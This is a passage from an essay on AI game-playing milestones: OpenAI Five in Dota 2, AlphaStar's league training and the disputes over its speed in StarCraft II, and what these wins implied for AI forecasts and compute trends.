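| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | Won 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 (private) | Team Secret | Lost 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | Lost both games |
| 5 October 2018 (private) | Team Lithium | Won 3–0 |
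| 16 January 2019 (private) | SG Esports | Won 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 (private) | Alliance | Won 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | Won 2–0 |

For the third game of the 5 August match, OpenAI let the audience choose its program's heroes, and they deliberately picked a bad team (OpenAI, 2018). The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began, and it lost after 35 minutes. Choosing the right heroes mattered a great deal, even within a small pool.

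The two losses at The International in August 2018 were closer, and OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* reports that both teams spent some time trapping the bots in situations they were unable to escape. OpenAI had also changed an important rule less than a week before the first game. Until then, each hero had an indestructible courier that brought a steady supply of healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking. After the change, the team shared one courier, which the enemy could kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says this did not cause the losses and attributes them to too little training, bugs and the remaining scripts.

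OpenAI later attributed the program's improvement between these losses and the win over OG to eight times as much training computation. That was probably a large part of the reason, but over the same months OpenAI also made the network more than three times as large, added new inputs and gave the program control over more actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra computation.

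OG lost the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. OpenAI Five then played 7,257 public games in an event called OpenAI Five Arena and won about 99.4% of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games, some as soon as the heroes had been chosen. Excluding those games lowers the win rate only slightly, to about 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117). The event lasted only four days, though, and some of the 29 teams won more than once.

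OpenAI Five could also play alongside people, although it had trained only with copies of itself. OpenAI had expected this to require special training. The company's evidence for this ability was mostly that testers enjoyed playing with their computer teammates and felt supported by them, which does not show how much worse a mixed team played.

### Objections to the restrictions and the reaction time

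The version that OpenAI presented in June 2018 left out Roshan and wards, which players place on the map to see hidden areas. Both teams had to use the same five heroes. Inverse compared the restricted game to Tee-ball, a simplified form of baseball for young children. A strong amateur player in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot* found the program absurdly impressive but thought the restrictions avoided much of the long-term planning, such as choosing heroes and items to suit the enemy team.

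OpenAI met many of these objections. By August it had added Roshan and wards, enlarged the pool to 18 heroes and let the program choose among them. But scripts still bought the items when the program played OG, so the network never had to plan its purchases around the enemy. GosuGamers' *OpenAI next TI champions* pointed out that even that match did not follow the usual professional format. OG lost at a restricted version of Dota 2, so the result doesn't show who would have won the full game.

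Other critics thought the program had unfair physical advantages. The journalist Matthew Gault attributed its win on 5 August 2018 to "significant guardrails and an inhuman advantage", in an article quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot* had made a similar point about the one-on-one bot, which received exact distances that a human player must judge by eye.

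OpenAI Five's action rate was probably not a decisive advantage. It averaged 150 to 170 actions a minute in June 2018 and could not exceed 450. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) noted that speed helps less in Dota 2 than in StarCraft, because a player controls one hero instead of an army.

Reaction time was a more serious concern. The one-on-one bot reacted in 67 milliseconds and the June 2018 system in 80, much faster than a person. In July, OpenAI raised this to 200 and said it saw no evidence that the program played differently, since its strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. The final system observed the game every four frames, and its response took effect four frames after each observation. Its reaction time therefore ranged from 167 to 267 milliseconds, depending on when an event occurred between observations, and averaged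 217. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a visual cue in a controlled test, and probably longer during a game.

The average delay was thus close to a human's by the time OpenAI Five beat OG. But the program still received all 16,000 values at every step, while a person has to move the view and click on units to get the same information. Berner and colleagues do not believe this seriously distorts the comparison with human players, but they did not test it by limiting how much the program could observe at once. They also list the removal of some "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, without explaining what they were. Versions that played before that date may have had information their opponents lacked.

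### How far OpenAI expected the method to reach

Berner and colleagues hypothesise that their methods can solve "any zero-sum two-team continuous environment" (one where one side's gain is the other's loss) if hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run in parallel. That would cover many competitive games, though they had tested the methods at full scale on only one. It would not cover most of the work that critics had in mind, which has no opposing team and no simulator that can run so many copies. OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of experience its methods required "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". It added that this limit might matter less than it seemed, because OpenAI had used the same training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block with only simulated practice.

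## AlphaStar and league training in StarCraft II, 2019

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2 and learned from hand-written rewards for gold, kills and deaths, whereas the final AlphaStar played the whole of StarCraft II and was rewarded mainly for winning. But AlphaStar also relied on people, because DeepMind trained it on almost a million recorded human games and used those games to guide the rest of its training.

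### What the network receives and chooses

AlphaStar's network receives a list of the visible units with their properties and a coarse overview of the map. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, relates the units to one another, and an LSTM like OpenAI Five's carries information from step to step. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next observation. The network picks these four parts one at a time, each depending on the ones before, so it never has to compare all 10^26 combinations.

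AlphaStar does not use tree search, so the skeptics' claim about look-ahead does not apply to it. Vinyals and colleagues present this as an advantage, because any errors in a search's model of the game would make its results worse.

### Imitation and human build orders

DeepMind trained one network for each of the three races on 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. It then trained them on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 on Battle.net, the game's online service, whose rating scale resembles Elo. After imitation alone, the three networks had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players.

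At this stage, a basic version of the network won 0% of its games against StarCraft II's built-in "elite" bot, which plays at about the level of a below-average human. Four additions to the network, including a transformer, raised the win rate to 87%, and the extra training on strong players' games raised it to 96%.

From each replay, DeepMind also extracted a summary called z. It lists the first 20 units and buildings a player made, in order, and everything the player had at any point in the game. The network learned to play differently depending on z. If z listed flying units, for example, the network learned to play as people do when building an air force.

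This mattered in the next stage, reinforcement learning. If a program that has learned to fight well with ground units tries flying units, it uses them badly and loses, so training makes it less likely to try them again. It would have to make thousands of good decisions in a row by chance to learn that flying units can win.

DeepMind used the human games in two ways to keep AlphaStar from entirely giving up the strategies that people use. In some training games, AlphaStar received z, a summary of the strategy in a human replay, and an extra reward for following it. The reward for the build order depended on the edit distance between AlphaStar's build order and the human's, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. If the human built A, B, C, D and AlphaStar built A, C, D, the distance was 1. DeepMind also penalized AlphaStar whenever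 its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network.

As in Dota 2, the game's result alone was a weak signal. If AlphaStar launched a strong attack, blundered a minute later and lost, a simple update would make both the attack and the blunder less likely. DeepMind added a rule called the upgoing policy update, which uses what actually happened in the game only while the later actions are at least as good as expected. At the blunder, it replaces the rest of the game with the value network's prediction, so the attack still gets credit. This rule raised the win rate from 73% to 82% in a test against a fixed set of opponents.

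### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by playing only against its latest version. It starts by always playing rock. Paper beats rock, so training moves it to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each new version wins every game against the one before it, but the fourth version is identical to the first.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by training against all earlier versions. Suppose the pool of opponents contains one version that plays rock and one that plays paper. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, paper averages +0.5 against the pool, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the next version plays paper again. Once the pool contains three paper players and one rock player, scissors averages +0.5 and paper only +0.25, so the next version plays scissors. Over many rounds the pool approaches equal shares of all three, where no choice wins on average.

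According to DeepMind, this method was still not enough for StarCraft. A rock-paper-scissors player can switch to paper at once, but a StarCraft program needs a lot of practice before a new strategy works. The main program may therefore drop a strategy that, with practice, would have countered one of its own usual tactics.

DeepMind's solution was to train other agents to find those habits. Suppose the main agent plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An "exploiter" that always plays paper wins 40% of their games and loses 30%. It would lose every game to a scissors player, but its purpose is only to expose the main agent's overuse of rock. The league keeps a copy of the exploiter as an opponent, and the main agent has to play rock less often to stop losing to it.

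### How the league worked

The league trained 12 agents at once and regularly stored frozen copies of them as opponents. By the end it had almost 900 of these copies.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents, 50% all stored players, 15% stored players that are causing it trouble | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Current main agents, or their older copies if it is losing too often | After each stored copy |
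| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All stored players | 25% chance after each stored copy |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Resetting exploiters to the imitation network lets them find a different weakness next time.

The league also chose difficult opponents more often. The probability that agent A plays a stored opponent B is proportional to

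(1 − x)^p

where x is the share of games A wins against B, and p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose p = 2 and A wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. Fictitious self-play would give each a third, and waste many games on an opponent that A already beats. OpenAI Five used a simpler form of the same idea in the fifth of its games that it played against older versions.

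The stored players did form cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycles of three in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters made up most of the league, but that explains only a small part of the difference. The newer main agents consistently beat the older ones, which suggests that their training was not cycling.

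### How much depended on human games

DeepMind ran its ablations in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and only main agents. The ratings below are on a scale where a bot that does nothing scores 0.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
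| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders (z) as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was worse than the easiest bot in the table. When training started from the imitation network, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. The big gain came from keeping the program close to human strategies while it trained. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without any human games.

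The ablation tests were too short to rule out that AlphaStar could have learned without human data. Each lasted 10^10 steps, which the full system's hardware could process in a little over two days, whereas the full training took 44 days. AlphaGo Zero also started slowly. But DeepMind thought there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies in such a complex game without prior knowledge.

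Exploiters also helped, but less. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Some of this gain may have come from the extra computation used to train the exploiters.

Another test compared ways of choosing training opponents. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 for the mixture of methods DeepMind used, but its lowest win rate against any of its own earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. Plain self-play therefore produced a strong player that had forgotten how to beat some old opponents, a weakness barely reflected in its rating.

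Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge the limits of depending on human data. Imitation works only in fields with many human examples, and choosing what to put into z required knowledge of StarCraft. They describe the learning algorithm as general, but the claim that people shaped the setup by hand applies more to AlphaStar than to AlphaZero.

### Computing power and experience

Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs. Together they used 384 TPUs, for a total of about 46 TPU-years. Each agent also needed 16,000 StarCraft games running at once, on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each.

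The January version had trained each agent on 16 TPUs for 14 days. Its most experienced agents gained 200 years of play, or about 10 million ten-minute games. The paper on the final version gives no figure in years, but a rough estimate is 1,100 years per agent over 44 days. The system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent and used each step twice, and a step lasted about 0.37 seconds of game time.

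Each race's network could play against all three races, but DeepMind did not test whether skill with one race helped in learning another. It also did not test AlphaStar on new maps. Blizzard, which makes StarCraft, changed the set of maps a few weeks before the online test, and DeepMind had AlphaStar play only on the four that stayed in use.

### The matches against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind kept AlphaStar's December 2018 wins over TLO and MaNa secret until 24 January 2019. MaNa beat a new prototype in a live game that day, making the overall score 10–1 in AlphaStar's favor. Newcomb (2019), in *Have Hope, Humanity*, took the single win as a small sign of hope for people.

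The conditions favoured AlphaStar in several ways. The Escapist objected to DeepMind's claim that the matches had no game restrictions. AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, one of six possible match-ups, and the games used a single map. TLO, who normally played Zerg, was using his second-best race. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that the two players also faced a different agent in every game. A weakness that a player noticed in one game might be missing from the next opponent.

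AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from its units. Only the prototype that lost to MaNa had to move a camera, as human players do.

### Speed or strategy

The bigger argument was about speed, which players measure in actions per minute (APM). A player who can give many precise orders during a StarCraft fight has an advantage, because they can pull back damaged units and send others in their place.

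DeepMind reported that AlphaStar acted more slowly on average than its opponents, with 277 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 390 and TLO's 678, and that it took 350 milliseconds on average to react. These averages don't show how fast each player acted in a fight. Human APM also often includes unnecessary key presses, and a player can repeat an order many times a second by holding down a key. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note saying that such repetition had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's useful actions sometimes came in faster bursts than either player's.

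Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the project, said in an online discussion archived by gwern that AlphaStar was limited to 600 actions per minute (APM) over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 and 300 over a minute. Ars Technica, in an article quoted by Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?*, pointed out that 600 APM over five seconds allows 50 actions, and that the program could use them all in the first second.

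Aleksi Pietikäinen made the strongest accusation, writing in a widely shared article that AlphaStar was winning "specifically because it is demonstrating superhuman execution". His explanation, as Boing Boing summarised it, was that AlphaStar had learned to click needlessly from human replays, and DeepMind had to set the limit high so that these clicks would not use up its allowance. This is a guess about DeepMind's reasons. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Did AlphaStar just click faster* pointed out that the explanation weakens the accusation, because any needless clicks in AlphaStar's total would make its real speed lower than it looked.

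Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, tried to settle the question by examining replays. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average than MaNa (180 against 270) and a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably decided the game.

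Korzekwa then compared APM during fights only. In 15 games between professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and he found no clear case above about 450. In every game against MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more without wasted actions. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he was less sure than many critics. He had to judge which actions belonged to a fight, and he was not an expert player.

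His figures are much lower than the 1,000 APM over five seconds given in the LessWrong thread's summary of Pietikäinen's article, and they are easier to reconcile with the limits Vinyals described. They are still high enough to support the complaint. A player in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) noted that in one game AlphaStar controlled Stalkers, a type of ranged unit, in three places at once and beat an army of Immortals, which are normally effective against Stalkers.

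Speed alone does not explain the wins, however. Earlier StarCraft bots could perform tens of thousands of actions a minute and see the whole map, yet they had not beaten even strong amateurs. AlphaStar must have been much better than these bots at deciding what to build and when to fight. But the ten games cannot show whether its decisions were also better than MaNa's, because it had both advantages in all of them.

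DeepMind replied that AlphaStar won through better decisions, not through its click rate, reaction time or view of the map. It had trained a version that had to move a camera to see different parts of the map, and this version reached almost the same rating as the one without a camera. That is useful evidence about the camera, but not about speed, since DeepMind did not report slowing either version down. The ratings also came from games against other AlphaStar agents, and MaNa beat the camera version in their only game.

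### The online test and its limits

For the version that played on Battle.net from July 2019, DeepMind changed the conditions in consultation with TLO and other professionals.

| Condition | Matches in December 2018 | Final version on Battle.net |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map, except hidden areas | Camera, plus an overview map |
| Speed limit | 600 APM over 5 seconds, with lower limits over longer periods | 22 actions per 5 seconds, including camera moves |
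| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | 1 | 4 |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players the service matched with it, who did not know which opponent was AlphaStar |
| Result | Won 10 of 10 | Won 61 of 90 |

The two speed limits use different units. One of AlphaStar's actions can select units, choose an ability and pick a target, and the game may count that as three actions. In replays that players believed to be AlphaStar's, Korzekwa found peaks of about 380 actions per minute (APM), and these did not occur in combat.

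The final version was rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. On average, that put it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in Europe, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Roughly 60 players were rated above its Protoss network and 220 above its Zerg network. Each rating is based on 30 games, so the order of the three races is more certain than the exact ranks.

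These results show that AlphaStar did not need superhuman bursts of speed to reach Grandmaster, the highest league. A test of different speed limits supports this, since agents trained with half the standard action limit were rated 1,536, almost the same as the 1,540 at the full limit. Removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392, possibly because the agents spent their training perfecting fights instead of learning varied strategies. But the agents in this test played only against other programs, and the extra speed might have helped more against humans.

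The online test does not show that AlphaStar would have beaten MaNa under the new limits. DeepMind had estimated the January agents' rating at around 7,000, well above the final version's best public rating. TLO's rating, about 6,336, was also slightly above that best. By the paper's formula, he would win about 54% of games against AlphaStar's final Protoss network.

AlphaStar also kept some advantages over people. It received exact information that a human has to remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy unit could attack again. It could select any group of its units directly and, for some orders, target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person could. TLO said the new version "feels very fair", but he had advised DeepMind and was an author of the paper.

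Perfect fairness may be impossible to define. A commenter on LessWrong, discussing *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, noted that critics could go on to demand a virtual mouse and then a limit on how much of the screen the program takes in. A commenter in the earlier thread suggested the simpler experiment of playing StarCraft at a tenth of its normal speed. People would have time to carry out their plans precisely, so a program would need better plans to win.

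### Weaknesses that players found

In the live game, MaNa repeatedly harassed the prototype's base, and the prototype failed to manage its army sensibly in response. Korzekwa considers three explanations: the prototype may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more than its seven days of training, or all the agents may have had such weaknesses and MaNa needed several games to find one. He favours the first two. The agents that beat TLO had trained for about as long as the prototype and had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa.

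The online games give some support to the third explanation. Players who thought they had faced AlphaStar posted replays in which it trapped itself in its own base with its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous passage to reach a single enemy, or kept using a strategy that was clearly failing. A Dutch player known as Lowko beat an opponent he later identified as AlphaStar, which had carried workers into his base by air to fight his units. These games were played in the summer, so some may have involved a version that was still in training. MaNa said in October that he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version.

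AlphaStar's training was supposed to remove weaknesses like these. To check, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 agents to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with flying units, and the main agents learned to beat more and more of them. But DeepMind chose those strategies in advance. A person who can play the same agent many times may find a strategy that no exploiter agent tried, as researchers later did with Go programs. Players on Battle.net could not do this because AlphaStar played anonymously under several accounts. DeepMind had stopped an earlier round of testing when players found out which account it was using.

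Korzekwa cautiously concludes from AlphaStar's mix of skill and obvious mistakes that either AI can plan far ahead and balance competing priorities, or StarCraft requires less of these abilities than people thought. The online results fit both explanations, since a program that never changes a failing plan still beat most of the Grandmasters it met.

### What StarCraft shares with Go

Like Dota 2, StarCraft hides much of the map and runs in real time. It also has far too many possible actions to list. AlphaStar is therefore further evidence against the view that deep reinforcement learning works only when a program can see everything and has time to search.

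Like Go, though, StarCraft has a clear winner, starts afresh each match, and lets a program train against an opponent that improves along with it. It is also a perfect simulator of itself. A replay file contains only the players' commands, and running them through the game again reproduces the whole match. DeepMind could run 192,000 games at once, and mistakes in them wasted only computing time.

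During training, the simulator gave AlphaStar's value network the opponent's observations, which are hidden in normal play, and this made the network's predictions more accurate. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games, and agents trained without it won 22%. AlphaStar needed the opponent's view only during training, but a self-driving car cannot learn this way from ordinary traffic, because no one can record everything that the other drivers see.

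## What compute and victories implied for forecasts, 2016–2019

People used the wins at Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft to estimate how far away general AI was. Some looked at how much sooner than expected each win came, others at how fast the computing power behind the wins was growing. Both groups had to assume that progress on games is evidence of progress elsewhere, which the skeptics disputed.

### Whether AlphaGo was ahead of schedule

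Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* that a program would need about another decade to beat a top Go player. The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the researcher Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), disputed that experts had agreed on this timeline. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, had told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year.

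Brundage also thought that people gave AlphaGo's algorithm credit for gains that came from hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo was rated around 2,200 with 48 CPUs and one GPU, and well over 3,000 with 280 GPUs. Crazy Stone, rated 1,929, used slightly fewer CPUs and no GPU. The one-GPU version's lead of about 270 points is enough to win about 83% of games, so Brundage understated it when he called that version only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. But he was right that the extra hardware added far more. Nobody had run Crazy Stone on a similar cluster, so it is unclear how much of AlphaGo's lead would have remained on equal machines.

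DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, including experts in computer Go. One or two people at Facebook had built a program that used neural networks and rose two or three dan ranks in a few months. Go programs were therefore already improving quickly, and a large, well-funded team could be expected to make some extra progress.

Brundage also inferred that if more processors could take the same program from amateur to professional strength, human players occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. He suggested that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, faster machines might have taken its program from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. The date of such a win depends partly on when somebody decides to pay for it, so a forecaster who watches only small projects may get little warning.

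He then extrapolated DeepMind's hardware results to the longer thinking times of the Lee match. This produced a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's, and he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. AlphaGo won, but this does not confirm the extrapolation, because DeepMind had also improved the program. In 2017 Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so in December 2018, under conditions that favoured it.

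Drawing strong conclusions from a few games was risky even for people who expected fast progress. After AlphaGo's second win over Lee, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote an essay about how its games looked evenly matched to human observers but ended in its favour. By the time the essay appeared a few days later as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he had added a note that AlphaGo's loss in game four at least partly invalidated the essay.

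Brundage distinguished general methods from general systems. He saw AlphaGo as progress on "general approaches for building narrow systems". A general system would also need transfer, where nothing had yet succeeded as AlphaGo had. He named two results that would raise his estimate of how general the methods were: similar strength from self-play alone, and superhuman play at other games with policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero achieved both within two years. By his distinction, they strengthened the case that the methods were general but were little evidence about general systems.

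### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would advance. Yudkowsky thought that one project might rapidly become more capable than the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected many companies to improve AI gradually, by accumulating specialised components and knowledge of particular fields.

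In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side. He took Hanson's view to imply that a new design would struggle to replace accumulated human knowledge, and that no single laboratory would pull far ahead of everyone else with a simple system. Yet AlphaGo Zero ignored centuries of Go theory and played better than its predecessors. He also pointed out that in two years Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person. No program had redesigned itself along the way, although he had stressed self-improvement as the mechanism in the debate.

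Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He argued that if progress must be slow and specific to each field even for systems with humanlike generality, it should not have been so fast for AlphaGo, which lacked that generality.

Hanson replied that computer science already had simple tools in many fields that outperform people at particular tasks, such as linear regression and methods for sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as an impressive addition to them. But programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and he expected broad AI to need such combinations too. He therefore considered one more tool little evidence either way. He thought that average progress across all fields had been slow, and estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

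Hanson did not deny that a single idea can sometimes make a big difference. In *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier reply to Yudkowsky about Go, he argued that such jumps are rare and that most value comes from many small improvements. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, more examples of large jumps could change his mind, as could evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important design feature.

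DeepMind's lead in Go did not last, which weakens one part of Yudkowsky's case. Facebook reproduced the method, and KataGo then greatly reduced the compute it required. A laboratory that publishes its methods can lose its lead quickly, though secrecy might preserve it for longer.

Yudkowsky's argument about speed mixes calendar time with experience. AlphaGo Zero needed little calendar time because a simulator could run millions of games in three days. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply, writing that Hanson's side could say the wider world contains facts that are slow to learn however fast a machine thinks. He wanted people who relied on this assumption to write it down and watch for evidence against it. The skeptics' claim about simulators is close to this assumption, and another win at a board game would not test it.

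I think Hanson is right that one program could not settle the dispute. A long series of systems that handled more kinds of task without becoming more complicated would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Several years later, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo said he thought the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued the pattern, because a simple standard design with a lot of computation beat more specialised programs without extra training for each task.

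### The game questions in the 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, soon after the Lee match, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, seven of which involved playing games well. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined the answers into one forecast for each milestone.

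| Game | What the program had to do | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Play new levels better than the best people | 3 |
| Poker | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 |
| StarCraft II | Beat the best players at least half the time, given a video of the screen | 6 |
| Half of the Atari games | Beat human novices after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 |
| All Atari games | Beat professional testers with no game-specific knowledge | 8.8 |
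| A randomly chosen computer game | Match a human novice after less than ten minutes of play | 12.4 |
| Go | Beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played | 17.6 |

Go has the latest date even though AlphaGo had just beaten Lee. The question included the estimate by Lake and colleagues that Lee had played about 50,000 games, which made the skeptics' complaint about experience part of the test. AlphaGo Zero did not meet this standard, since even its three-day run used nearly 100 times as many games. The question does not specify whether games that a program plays out inside its search count towards the limit.

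The exact dates deserve little weight. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports separate results for two wordings of the question. Respondents asked when a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached gave a median of 8.5 years for Go. Those asked for the chance within a fixed number of years gave a median of only 25% within 20 years. The figure of 17.6 years combines these two groups, who disagreed mainly because of the wording.

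The Atari milestone came earlier than forecast. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari games in March 2020. In AI Impacts' *Atari early*, written soon afterwards, Grace judged that the survey's task was more likely than not already feasible. How early this was depends on how the 2016 answers are combined. The table implies a date of about 2025, and the median answer from those asked for a year was 2026. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) combines the answers differently and gets late 2033. A new group of researchers, asked five or six months before Agent57 was announced, still put the date at 2024.

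The same paper counts the poker milestone as met by Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University. Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, about when the respondents had expected. AlphaStar did not meet the StarCraft condition in 2019, because it received game data instead of video and some human players were still rated above it. EfficientZero later came close to the 20-minute Atari standard but needed two hours of play.

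Patrick Levermore checked all the narrow milestones in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), and judged that researchers had expected 9 to have happened by then and that 10 had. The researchers' Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace but not very good at picking which milestones would come first.

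### How fast training computation was growing

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (May 2018), which became known as "AI and Compute", estimates the computation used to train well-known AI systems. It begins with AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012 that trained for five or six days on two GPUs, or about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are at the top of its chart. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced about a 7-fold increase.

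Faster chips explain only part of this growth in compute. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It warned against being confident that the trend would soon stop, and argued that people should prepare for much more capable systems.

The same analysis includes results that needed very little computation. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total. DQN used about 0.00003, far less than AlexNet, even though it needed hundreds of hours of play for each Atari game. A program can therefore need much experience but little computation, so the skeptics' complaints about the two are separate.

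Ryan Carey argued that the growth could not last because it would become too expensive. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated the limit as follows:

1. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days and probably cost about $10 million.
2. Computation in the largest runs grows tenfold in about a year, but its price falls tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run therefore rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
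3. The United States government spent about 1% of a year's GDP on the Manhattan Project, which would be about $200 billion in 2018. The trend would reach that sum in 5 to 6 years.
4. A company that could spend $20 billion on one run would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.
5. If new chips made computation 1,000 times cheaper, the trend could continue for another 3 or 4 years.

Carey's formula for the second step inverts one of the rates. With that corrected, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, which moves the government's limit about six months earlier but does not change his conclusion.

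The trend ended sooner than his upper limits allowed. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee in 2018 that he expected it to continue for five more years. If it had continued, the largest training run in mid-2020 would have used about 500 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used less than twice as much. AlphaGo Zero had been an outlier, so a trend line ending with it looked steeper than the trend was for most systems.

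Carey also asked what the trend might reach before it stopped. The median estimate he used for simulating a human brain through 18 years of childhood was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have reached within 3.5 years. But the estimates ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days to 70 trillion, and AlphaGo Zero had already passed the lowest. Carey said that enough computation would produce an adult's abilities only with an algorithm as efficient as a person's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data.

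To allow for slower learning, he considered a machine that needed 2.5 million games, as many as AlphaGo Zero took to become superhuman. At an hour each, those games would last about 285 years. Running a simulated brain for that long instead of 18 years would take 16 times as much computation, which the trend would have reached in another 14 months. Slow learning hardly matters on this calculation, but it assumes that more computation can provide more experience, which is true of Go and much less true of work that has no simulator.

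The limit on spending can support opposite forecasts. *On AI and Compute* discusses Ben Garfinkel, who was pessimistic about what the trend implied, largely because he expected the trend to stop soon. The post also raises the question of whether AI systems might have more computing power than the brain by then. Having more computing power than a brain would not make a system as capable as one, for the reasons Carey gave.

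### Whether heavy computation is a defect

Skeptics saw the computing power behind the wins as a reason to discount them. Richard Sutton took nearly the opposite view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), arguing that 70 years of AI research had shown general methods that exploit computation to be "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". In his account, building in researchers' own knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back, and a method that scales with computation eventually does better. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation.

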